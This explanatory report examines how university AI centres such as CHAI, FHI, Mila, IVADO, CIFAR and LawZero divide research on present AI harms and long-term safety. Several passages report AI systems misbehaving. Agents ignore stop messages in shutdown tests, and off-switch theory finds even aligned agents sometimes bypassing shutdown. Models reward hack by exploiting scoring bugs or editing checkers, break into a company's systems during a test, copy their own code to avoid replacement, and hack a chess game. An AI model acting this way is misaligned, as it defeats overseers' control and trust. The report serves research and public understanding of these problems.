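# How academic AI centres combine work on present harms with long-term safety research

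## What near-term and long-term mean, and how universities came to study both

Many universities now run research centres that study how artificial intelligence affects people. Some of this work concerns near-term harm, the damage that AI systems in use already cause or are about to cause, such as discrimination, disinformation or wrong answers people rely on. Other work concerns long-term risk, meaning possible large-scale damage from more capable systems, including the chance that people lose control of them. Some centres study only one of these, while others, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, study both.

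In February 2025, CHAI's senior scientist addressed political bias in chatbots in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). The paper starts from an experiment that Yujin Potter and colleagues ran in early 2024. After people talked about politics with several language models, those of every political leaning were more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade them. Stray proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. People on each side of a dispute are asked whether an answer fairly includes their view, and the chosen answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

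Three months earlier, six CHAI researchers had published *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a mathematical paper on when AI agents would do best to avoid being switched off. Such agents carry out tasks over many steps on their own. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, while the assistant knows only which of the two its code will work on. Matching code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (minus 5), and old code simply fails on the new one (minus 1). If the assistant always asks first, the pair can expect 1 point at best, because the person cannot see the code and must decide based on the operating system alone. If the assistant runs old code without asking, and asks only about new code,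 the expected score rises to 1.75. So even an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person does best here by sometimes bypassing the off switch.

Work on chatbot bias and work on agents that might defeat their off switches share an employer and even some ideas. For example, Stray rejects the idea of fixing chatbot bias by training a model never to shift anybody's opinion, using an argument that AI safety researchers made about robots in 2016. A robot penalised for every change in its surroundings will also resist changes that other people make. Similarly, a chatbot trained never to shift opinions would hide facts, or lie, to stop its users from changing their minds. Timing distinguishes the two kinds of work less well than it seems to, even though people use chatbots today and the agent that defeats its off switch is a future concern.

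### The vocabulary

Bias is a systematic tilt in a system's output for or against a group or a point of view, as when a hiring tool scores women's applications below equally good ones from men. Disinformation is false or misleading material that somebody spreads on purpose, such as thousands of machine-written posts saying that an open polling station has closed. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should in actual use. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a company's test of chatbots on news topics, about 30% of the answers contained at least one checkable factual error, which is a reliability problem even if no one meant to deceive.

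Robustness means continuing to perform well when inputs change or an adversary tampers with them. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes a failure of robustness in which CHAI researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a crude strategy that a human opponent would have seen through. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. A video recommender is misaligned in a small way if it maximises viewing time when its users would rather stop watching. Interpretability covers methods for finding out how a model reaches its outputs, often by examining its internal workings. A researcher might use them to check whether an X-ray classifier relies on the lung or on a marker that one hospital leaves on its films.

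Two research communities have formed around these problems. AI ethics studies fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects, and publishes mainly at two conferences, FAccT and AIES. AI safety studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from behaving dangerously. This division only partly matches the one between near-term and long-term work. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) listed CHAI among safety organisations when it assembled a collection of AI safety papers, though CHAI also works on chatbot neutrality.

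### What an academic centre is

A centre of this kind is usually small, with a director, some professors who also teach in a department, a few postdoctoral researchers and a group of doctoral students who do much of the research. Russell reports that in the year to April 2023, CHAI's students published 32 papers, and four students finished doctorates and left for DeepMind, another Berkeley laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and FAR.ai, a new safety research company. Staff also advised on draft AI rules in the EU and the US and helped write a Supreme Court brief on social media algorithms.

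Donors often fund these centres. CHAI lists three philanthropic sponsors (Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust) and one research institute, CITRIS. The largest known sum is $11,955,246 over five years, which Open Philanthropy recommended to renew a grant from August 2016. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022. Other centres rely more on public grants or their universities.

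Universities are free to study AI products they do not sell, but companies can build more. Industry produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies can also see how customers use their products, while universities have to recruit and pay people to find out. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper costs under a thousand dollars and a rigorous study of people using AI costs up to hundreds of thousands. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared six leading American universities with five AI companies and found that the universities had published more than twice as many papers on generative AI, but the companies' papers drew about three and a half times as many citations each.

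Government safety institutes are the newest of these bodies. They test models and advise the state. Their independence varies, and some sit inside government departments and others outside, as *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes. They have a public mandate, whereas an academic centre's work is guided mostly by its staff's curiosity and the terms of its grants.

### Four dimensions in place of one divide

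*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Prunkl and Whittlestone, two researchers at centres of this sort, is the fullest attempt to define "near-term" and "long-term". They reviewed the definitions then in use and found that they mixed several questions together. One widely read career guide defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is "grappling with" them today) and long-term issues by the technology involved (they depend on much more advanced AI). An issue can therefore be near-term by one criterion and long-term by the other.

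They proposed four dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood, or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work take in effects of every size, or give priority to very large ones?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two are possible meanings of "near" and "long", while the other two are closer to reasons a researcher might give for choosing a topic. Someone who insists on solid evidence will tend to work on today's systems, and someone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes will have to accept some speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension causes much of the split between the two camps.

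Treating the dimensions as one can obscure what people disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. But Bostrom's argument never depended on their arriving soon. Arguing about dates hid their disagreement over whether the problem was important and tractable enough to work on now. Researchers can also overlook whole topics. For example, injustice that present-day algorithms make permanent is a long-term effect of current technology, so it has no obvious place in a simple near/long split.

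Prunkl and Whittlestone did not grade the three cases below, so the placements are open to argument.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Current | Immediate, though a lost career start can matter for decades | High where auditors can get at the data | Serious for each applicant, large if many employers buy the same tool |
| AI-written propaganda | Current, and likely to improve | From a single election to lasting distrust | High that people can produce it, lower on how far it moves opinion | From local to national |
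| An agent that evades shutdown | Mild forms in current agents, dangerous forms only in more capable ones | A spoiled task now, perhaps permanent loss of control later | Measured in tests, with the catastrophe still conjecture | Potentially the highest of the three |

The hiring tool fits the ordinary idea of a near-term problem fairly well. Propaganda fits it less well, because the technology already exists but the gravest effects would build up slowly. The agent that evades shutdown is the hardest to classify. A few years ago nearly everyone would have put it at the long-term end of all four dimensions, but researchers now test products on sale for this behaviour.

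In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a message telling the agent to stop into recorded work sessions of AI agents, to see how it would respond. They ran 63,000 tests, giving seven models six kinds of stop message at ten points in each session, along with a tool for checking that the message came from an authorised person. Most models nearly always stopped. The worst result came from the open model Qwen 3.8 27B, which did not stop in 11.7% of tests on one set of tasks. In a smaller test without the checking tool, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23.0%.

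On the tasks where Qwen did worst, agents most often carried on because, by their own account, the message looked suspicious. Suspicion is sometimes right. The researchers also hid fake stop messages in files, and some of the models that stopped most obediently stopped for those too. Ignoring a stop message because it looks suspicious, or to finish a bug fix, is quite different from scheming to stay switched on. Still, part of the shutdown problem is now a near-term concern, while the rest remains a long-term one.

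The four dimensions are not independent, as Prunkl and Whittlestone concede, and placing an issue on them means answering questions that nobody can yet answer well, such as whether advanced AI threatens human survival. They also do not settle priorities. Two people can agree on every cell of a table like the one above and still disagree about how a centre should fill a single post, because one thinks the worst-off people alive today come first and the other gives equal weight to people not yet born.

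### When the centres opened

The founding dates of six well-known centres show both agendas finding a home in universities:

- 2005: Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford (closed in 2024).
- 2012: Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, University of Cambridge.
- August 2016: Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley; Rice, in *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, cites the university's announcement of August 29.
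- October 2016: Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, University of Cambridge.
- 2017: AI Now Institute, then part of New York University.
- About 2019: Stanford Center for AI Safety.

The two oldest centres began by studying several threats to humanity as a whole, including AI, before progress in machine learning brought AI into hiring, policing and medicine. Three more opened within about fifteen months of each other in 2016 and 2017, when that progress was clear, and they took different directions. Prunkl and Whittlestone place AI Now squarely in the category of current systems and immediate effects. They place Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, in the category of long-term effects of both current and advanced systems, and they show the Leverhulme Centre covering a much wider range. CHAI's stated concern was control, and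 its mission is based on the expectation that machines will eventually outperform people across a wide range of objectives.

### A boundary that moves

The capabilities dimension measures distance from current AI, which keeps changing. A topic can therefore move from long-term to near-term even if the researchers who study it do not change their work.

Goal misspecification is the clearest example. It means giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers want, so that it does well on the objective but fails to do what they want. In 2016, work on the problem was largely theoretical. With no misbehaving product to examine, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled one human and one robot in *The Off-Switch Game*. They showed that a robot that takes its objective for granted has a reason to disable its off switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. Their solution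 was to leave the robot suitably uncertain about what the human wants.

By June 2025 there were plenty of examples of reward hacking, in which an AI system cheats to get a high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes systems from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high marks on the evaluation group's programming and research tasks. When asked, the same systems could recognise that users wanted something else. A university group soon built its own test, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave agents programming problems that they could solve honestly or fake, for example by editing the files that check the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now runs an automated monitor over the full record of a model's reasoning and actions to catch attempts at cheating. Axios' *The people testing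 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

Since that break-in, the security company Gray Swan has launched a public scoreboard called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results of the tracker's cheating test, which has 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker also tests models for ideological bias, so it covers both of the concerns that CHAI pursued in separate papers.

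The percentages depend heavily on the test. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, a rival measure from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, while the next most honest model cheats 39% of the time. The gap between models is probably more informative than any single figure.

The implications for loss of control are harder to judge. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. That inference is reasonable, but a scoreboard of 25 scenarios cannot test it. CHAI's director, Stuart Russell, goes much further in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, arguing that AI has crossed a threshold beyond which systems achieve their objectives whether or not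 these match what people want. In terms of the four dimensions, cheating is now a matter of current capabilities and fairly certain evidence, but the extreme outcome that first made people worry about it is as disputed as before.

The shift is already changing how safety researchers spend their time. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that the recent incidents had made the work feel more urgent and were pushing researchers towards immediate practical measurements and fixes, perhaps delaying longer-term scientific understanding.

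## How Montreal's AI institutes divide the work

If a topic can change from a long-term concern to a near-term one while its researchers keep doing the same work, institutes need another way to decide who works on what. Mila, Montreal's largest AI institute, divides its work among teams. IVADO, a research consortium of Quebec universities, splits its AI safety programme into research axes. CIFAR, a national research organisation, chooses projects grant by grant, and LawZero is a separate nonprofit that Mila's founder set up to pursue one idea. Several researchers take part in more than one of these arrangements.

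### Teams inside Mila

Mila is a nonprofit that grew out of a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill University. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded the institute, which now has a community of about 1,500 people. Its academic members hold university posts, and many run their own laboratories, so the division of work depends largely on what each professor wants to study.

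Mila groups bias, models that confidently state falsehoods, and the alignment and control of AI systems under one heading on its *Responsible AI* web page. The papers it lists there cover very different subjects. One adds fairness requirements to the problem of choosing whom to reach first in a social network so that a message spreads as far as possible. Another is about extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI, and its authors include Mila's David Krueger and CHAI's Stuart Russell.

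Mila's disinformation research has links to safety organisations too. Jean-François Godbout, a Mila member at Université de Montréal, is running experiments in English and French on how well AI can correct people's factual misconceptions. The results will go into open-source fact-checking tools such as Veracity. The team includes researchers from FAR.AI, a safety organisation, and Goodfire, an interpretability company (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

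The AI Safety Studio has a manager and a list of things to deliver, unlike a professor's laboratory. Mila created it in summer 2025 as one of three studios (the others are for humanity and climate) to turn academic research into usable tools, according to *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* in University Affairs. That October, Mila (2025) announced the Studio's first project, which is to build filters that stop chatbots from helping or encouraging young people to kill themselves. The Studio's three priorities are guardrails (external controls that block harmful exchanges), tests of how models behave over many turns of conversation, and research on aligning language models with human values. Federal money for AI safety paid for the project, so in Canada "AI safety" includes harm that chatbots may already be doing.

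Simona Gandrabur, who heads the Studio, had a lot to do with the choice of subject. She recounts in BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact* that when she joined Mila, she proposed redirecting its research towards chatbots and mental health. A small team can change direction quickly when a new harm appears, but this also means that alignment can remain a listed priority while the staff are busy with something else.

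The Studio has since produced a working tool, the Suicide Prevention Guardrail. Mila and ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for online safety, released an early version in July 2026 (Mila, 2026). The guardrail is a small language model that checks whether each chatbot reply encourages suicide or gives instructions for it. It can run on an ordinary computer, and developers can set how cautious it is.

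ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* gives the first test results. The model had an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held back from training. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful replies that the model flags), and a perfect score is 1. On a smaller, handmade set of indirect and coded examples, recall was about 0.89, so the model missed roughly one harmful reply in nine.

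The scores are good, but the test was easier than the problem that prompted the project. ROOST says work remains to make the tool effective on real chatbot output. The tool also judges one reply at a time, whereas Gandrabur worries about conversations that go wrong over months, and told BetaKit that the biggest obstacle was a lack of real data on how this happens. Mila originally also aimed to send users to public health services, but for now the tool only flags replies. University Affairs reported that a review after one year would measure how many cases of distress the filters caught and how often they raised false alarms, neither of which a test on synthetic examples can show.

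The release is part of the Studio's work on guardrails. Mila and ROOST plan later versions that take whole conversations into account, but their announcements of the tool do not mention alignment research.

### Research axes at IVADO

IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* sets out a programme with three axes. The first is about "short-term harms". It covers biases that language models pick up from their data and amplify, weaknesses that let attackers exploit AI agents on the web, and bad behaviour by agents that meet unfamiliar situations in the physical world. The second axis is interpretability, and the third is safe behaviour when several agents interact. IVADO does not call any of the axes long-term, but it justifies the programme partly by warning that future agents may deceive and manipulate people.

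The short-term axis is broader than its name suggests. One of its concerns is an agent that discovers on its own how to exploit another agent, which would have sounded speculative a few years ago. This risk has little in common with a hiring tool that marks women down, except that both could cause harm soon.

IVADO lists twelve projects and sixteen researchers, five of whom work on more than one project:

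- Aaron Courville: bias in language models, weaknesses in web agents, robust autonomous agents, and learning among several agents.
- Chris Pal: weaknesses in web agents, robust autonomous agents, and whether language models explain themselves faithfully.
- Gauthier Gidel: bias in language models and weaknesses in web agents.
- Dhanya Sridhar: symbolic models, which are meant to be easier to interpret, and learning among several agents.
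- Yoshua Bengio: symbolic models and efficient posterior inference, which means working out quickly how probable different explanations are, given the evidence.

Courville and Gidel are the clearest examples of researchers who study both an established near-term harm and the security of autonomous agents. But nobody on the list works on both bias and scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its overseers would not accept. The project to replicate findings about scheming has one researcher, David Krueger, who has no other project in the programme. The work on bias and the work on scheming therefore have the same funder but no staff in common. This may be a small example of what the researchers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, sharing an institution while keeping separate agendas. A list of names can't settle that, since people also talk in corridors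 and seminars, but it does show that formal roles overlap on robustness and agents, topics that fall between bias and scheming.

### Grants from the federal programme

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million, and gave C$27 million to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to run an independent research programme. Before appointing directors, CIFAR promised the programme would address both short-term and long-term risks. By February 2025 the plan was narrower. The co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, said they would begin with known current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that a much more intelligent AI might threaten human survival. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that they also excluded a present harm by ruling out research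 on AI's environmental effects, such as its energy use.

CIFAR had announced four rounds of awards by the end of March 2026. The first funded ten one-year projects (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The second funded two Solution Networks, which are larger teams with two years to build something usable (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). The third funded four alignment projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), and the fourth funded eight sociotechnical projects, which study AI together with the people and institutions around it (Davidson).

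The last three columns of the table group CIFAR's awards by the main problem in each project's description. CIFAR does not label its awards as near-term or long-term, so another reader might classify a few differently.

| Round | Awards | Each | Total | Near-term harm | Alignment | Hard to sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | C$1,000,000 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | C$1,400,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
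| Alignment, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 | C$660,000 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sociotechnical, March 2026 | 8 | Only a total given | Over C$1,000,000 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All rounds | 24 | | Over C$4,060,000 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

CIPHER is a typical near-term project. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building a system that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference online, and plan to distribute it through civil society organisations around the world. One of the Solution Networks is making a free tool to help courts spot fake evidence and documents in which a language model has invented material. Its co-director Maura Grossman wants a tool that can detect when its results are uncertain, because the users will include people without lawyers. The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which over 140 million people speak and which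 language models often misclassify as toxic or offensive.

Only three projects are clearly about alignment. Gillian Hadfield is using debate between AI agents to improve how they reason about social norms. Zhijing Jin hopes to use game theory to prove that groups of agents will stay within certain limits. Linglong Kong is studying whether corrective training can reliably remove problems such as deception from a model, or whether something more fundamental is needed.

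Some projects are hard to classify as work on either present harms or long-term safety. Bei Jiang's project, from the alignment round, studies how to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. The same statistics could apply to a chatbot that very occasionally gives a dangerous answer and to an agent that very occasionally evades its overseers. Gidel's automated search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards is similarly hard to classify. Jackie Cheung and Jin Guo study human control, but of coding assistants that programmers already use. Yonatan Kahn's project uses simulated physics data to study how AI systems learn and doesn't address a particular harm.

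The remaining five are harder to place because each mixes the two agendas. Bengio wants better explanations of what language models produce, partly to monitor AI agents. Sheila McIlraith is turning documents such as training manuals into formal rules for agents at work. Among the sociotechnical projects, one adapts voting methods so that communities can steer a model's behaviour, one tries to give agents a better grasp of social context, and one would certify AI for particular professional roles.

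A project's vocabulary is a poor guide to whether it addresses present harms or long-term safety. "Deceptive alignment" usually means that a system behaves well in training while keeping other aims, but Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto uses the phrase for the risk that patients will trust a chatbot's advice more than they should because the chatbot seems empathetic. The table lists that project as near-term.

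CIFAR gave no separate sums for the eight sociotechnical projects. If they split C$1 million equally, work on near-term harm has received about C$2.5 million (62%), alignment C$430,000 (11%) and the mixed projects C$1.1 million (27%). Near-term work would still have the most funding if every mixed project counted as alignment. CIFAR may extend the four projects from the alignment round for a second year, at a further C$660,000, but this would not change which area has the most funding.

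The awards come to about 15% of the C$27 million, so later rounds could change the pattern. Memorial University's *Funding Tracker* lists a 2026 call for up to three more Solution Networks. The total also omits other work that the programme counts among its achievements. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) includes Mila's Studio and a study of eleven AI models by the Vector Institute in Toronto.

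The programme did not strictly apply its early exclusion of existential risk. Its first round included Hadfield's alignment project and Bengio's work on monitoring agents. Dedicated alignment money came eight months later, when CIFAR joined a funding coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute, so it may reflect a partner's priorities as much as a change of mind in Canada. Grant recipients can also work on both alignment and sociotechnical projects. Jin, who won one of the alignment awards, is on the sociotechnical project about social context with the University of Toronto's Matt Ratto.

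### LawZero, a separate organisation

Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director in March 2025, explaining that AI safety research was taking up time also needed for the director's administrative duties (Mila, 2025). LawZero, a nonprofit with more than 15 researchers, launched three months later. It described itself as a response to evidence that leading AI models were developing dangerous behaviour, including deception and self-preservation (LawZero, 2025). Its nonprofit status was supposed to insulate it from market and government pressures.

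That explains why LawZero is not a company, but it explains less well why LawZero is not a university laboratory, since Mila is a nonprofit too. Practical reasons probably mattered as well. LawZero has a single technical plan that needs a team working together, whereas doctoral students need their own thesis topics. LawZero also needs a lot of computing power, and Papernot told Lowey that for academics, even the federal government's C$2 billion for AI computing was "really just keeping us afloat".

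The plan is to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Most companies are developing agents, but Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and only to explain and predict. As Bengio describes it in *Introducing LawZero*, the system would treat what people write as observations to explain, without assuming it is true. Given one set of statements, it would estimate the probability of another. It could then act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and allowing the action only if the risk is low enough.

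This is the same basic arrangement as Mila's suicide filter, in which a separate model checks an output before it can do damage. But Scientist AI would have to detect almost any kind of harm, including harm that a capable agent might be trying to hide, whereas Mila's filter looks for one kind of harm in one reply. Mila's filter is available now, while LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

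LawZero says it hopes to reduce the dangers of algorithmic bias, misuse and loss of control. A guardrail that could recognise harm in general might well catch discrimination. But none of the incidents that Bengio gives as reasons for the project involves bias. They include a model that copied its own code to avoid replacement and another that hacked a chess game it was losing. Reducing bias seems to be more a hoped-for benefit of the design than a reason for it.

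Mila remained involved in long-term safety research after it lost Bengio as director and LawZero became the home of Scientist AI. Bengio stayed on as an adviser and core academic member, and still supervised dozens of students. Mila became LawZero's operating partner, and many of LawZero's researchers have connections to the institute. Bengio's university projects also look closely related to Scientist AI. The IVADO work on posterior inference deals with the kind of probability calculation that such a system would need, and the CIFAR grant is meant to lead to a guardrail for agents. Outsiders can easily confuse the two organisations' roles. For example, Be Giant's article credits Mila with building Scientist AI in the subheading, but credits LawZero in the text.

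Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, reports that Canada committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million to LawZero in September 2026. The combined sum, up to C$300 million, is about eleven times the budget of CIFAR's whole programme and will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Although near-term harm has probably received more than half of CIFAR's award money, the division of public money for AI safety in Canada is very different once LawZero is included.

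The government investment also complicates the case for independence, because LawZero wanted insulation from government pressure and two governments are now its largest known backers. In the announcement from LawZero (2026), ministers from both countries link the investment to technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign AI. That aim may be compatible with safety research for years. If the two conflict, LawZero could find it difficult to refuse the governments' requests, since it relies on their money for computing.

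### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first edition, published in January 2025, divided AI risks into malicious use, system malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), the malfunctions included bias, unreliability and loss of control. Grouping these together makes sense if the main question is what has gone wrong, because in all three an AI system can do damage that nobody intended, such as rejecting good job applicants or resisting correction.

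The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrows that scope to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition still groups reliability and loss of control under malfunctions, but it no longer includes bias in that category.

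The 2026 edition still covers scams, fake intimate images and effects on jobs, and it notes that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm, so the change is not a simple move from present harms to future ones. Of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, the new criterion is closer to capabilities than to the timing of impacts. (Prunkl was one of the edition's two lead writers.) Bias may have lost its place partly because it doesn't depend on frontier AI, since a fairly simple hiring tool can discriminate.

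Bengio and colleagues say the scope is narrower because careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and because other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, are assessing the broader concerns. Bengio helps to lead both reports. According to Mila, he and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chaired the UN panel's first preliminary report, which came out in July 2026.

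A change of chapter headings can affect which research gets funded. In early 2025, Papernot and Régis used the first edition, which included bias, as a guide when they chose CIFAR's opening research topics. Funders who use the second edition the same way will need another reason to support work like the Nigerian Pidgin project.

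## The case for giving each kind of work its own centre

Montreal's institutes share members and money across both kinds of research. Some people who care mainly about one kind think it does better in its own organisation, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Those who worry about loss of control want protection from the ordinary pressures of academic life, and those who worry about discrimination and exploitation want it from technology companies and the donors who pay for much of AI safety. Few have defended separation as a general principle, and their case appears mostly in the reasons founders, funders and critics gave for what they built or opposed.

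### Why long-term research might need shelter

The first argument for a separate long-term safety centre is that one more researcher can make a bigger difference on a serious problem that hardly anyone is working on than in a crowded field. When Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to help launch CHAI, it knew of no other funder likely to offer substantial money soon. It also thought Stuart Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. But a field needs more than one professor, and Open Philanthropy hoped a centre would give interested researchers a place to learn about the subject and perhaps build careers on it. It also hoped the centre would help establish AI safety as part of ordinary machine learning.

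The next premise is that long-term safety research needs lead time. A method for keeping control of very capable AI has to be ready before such AI exists, and the basic research may take many years. Waiting for clear evidence of harm is a poor strategy if the harm is irreversible. The argument requires only a fair chance that the research will take longer than the technology does, not a confident forecast of when the technology will arrive.

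Academic incentives are another reason for separate centres. Sandberg (2024) points out in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that funders like subjects that already have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and a new subject has none of these. Doctoral students also need papers within a few years. So a university that wants people to work on a neglected, slow and badly rewarded problem will have to protect them from these pressures.

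The claim that long-term safety research is neglected is now the easiest of these premises to dispute. In late 2023, Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* discussed research that described AI safety as a well-funded, well-connected community with growing influence over public debate. CHAI's annual workshop drew more than 200 people in 2024, and two governments have since put large sums into LawZero. Some long-term questions may still have too few researchers, but the field as a whole is less neglected than it was when CHAI opened.

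Recent AI progress both supports and weakens the argument for starting long-term safety research early. CHAI researchers published their theory of the off switch in 2016, and ten years later other researchers were testing whether commercial agents obey a message to stop, so starting early looks sensible in hindsight. But if very capable AI is close, there is now more reason to choose work that researchers can test on current models over projects that need another decade.

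Theory developed early can also fail to fit the machines that people later build. CHAI aims to turn AI research towards provably beneficial systems. Yet Russell acknowledges that nobody designs large language models in the traditional sense, and that they work on unknown principles. The 2016 solution needed a robot with the right amount of uncertainty about what its owner wanted. It isn't obvious how to build that uncertainty into a model trained mostly on text.

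### How the Future of Humanity Institute worked

The best test of the premise about incentives is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. According to the journalist Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its researchers did not have to teach, held very few planning meetings, and came under less and less pressure to publish in conventional ways. Contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg, who worked there almost from the beginning, estimates that about 30% of the people hired were asked to stay on. These terms let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but they protected the institute more than its staff, most of whom would soon need another job.

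In its early years, FHI could give its researchers little shelter from funders' demands. It had three salaried researchers besides its director, and its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. Staff wrote what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions that interested them more. They produced 40 journal papers in less than two years, but Sandberg suspects that a fair amount of this early output served the grants more than the institute's purpose. He is not a neutral source, and he also says that the same period produced widely cited work. Still, the argument for shelter predicts this kind of distortion.

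FHI's work on AI is the strongest evidence for separate centres. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to human survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. FHI also hired two technical AI safety researchers during that time, in 2011 and 2012. An ordinary grant would probably not have funded five years of work on a chapter that outgrew its original plan.

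Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. The staff looked for an overlooked topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted good people to it and then left it to others once it could survive elsewhere. This is an argument for giving a topic its own centre temporarily. AI safety is now an established subject, so someone who admired FHI's method might conclude that it should move back into ordinary departments and that a separate centre should work on something newer. FHI was moving towards newer topics in its last years, when it started a programme on whether AI systems could be sentient.

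FHI also engaged with the wider AI field. AI practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, so FHI's researchers began to publish at mainstream AI conferences, which Sandberg credits with helping to make the field respectable. Despite the institute's long-term focus, some of their work was immediately useful for making AI more reliable. Owain Evans and two junior colleagues helped to create a test of whether language models give true answers, and Ough reports that major developers still use it.

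### Why Oxford closed it

FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from hiring and raising money. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg describes this as gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. He recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the Future of Humanity Institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The closing statement on the institute's website also attributes it to administrative obstacles within the faculty.

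Oxford has said much less about the closure. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution, but gave no reason. The university told Ough that it regularly considers how best to structure its research, and that it decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

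Another possible cause of the closure is an email Bostrom sent in 1996, saying that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published it with an apology in January 2023 after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. Bostrom says it also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The scandal damaged FHI's reputation, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier.

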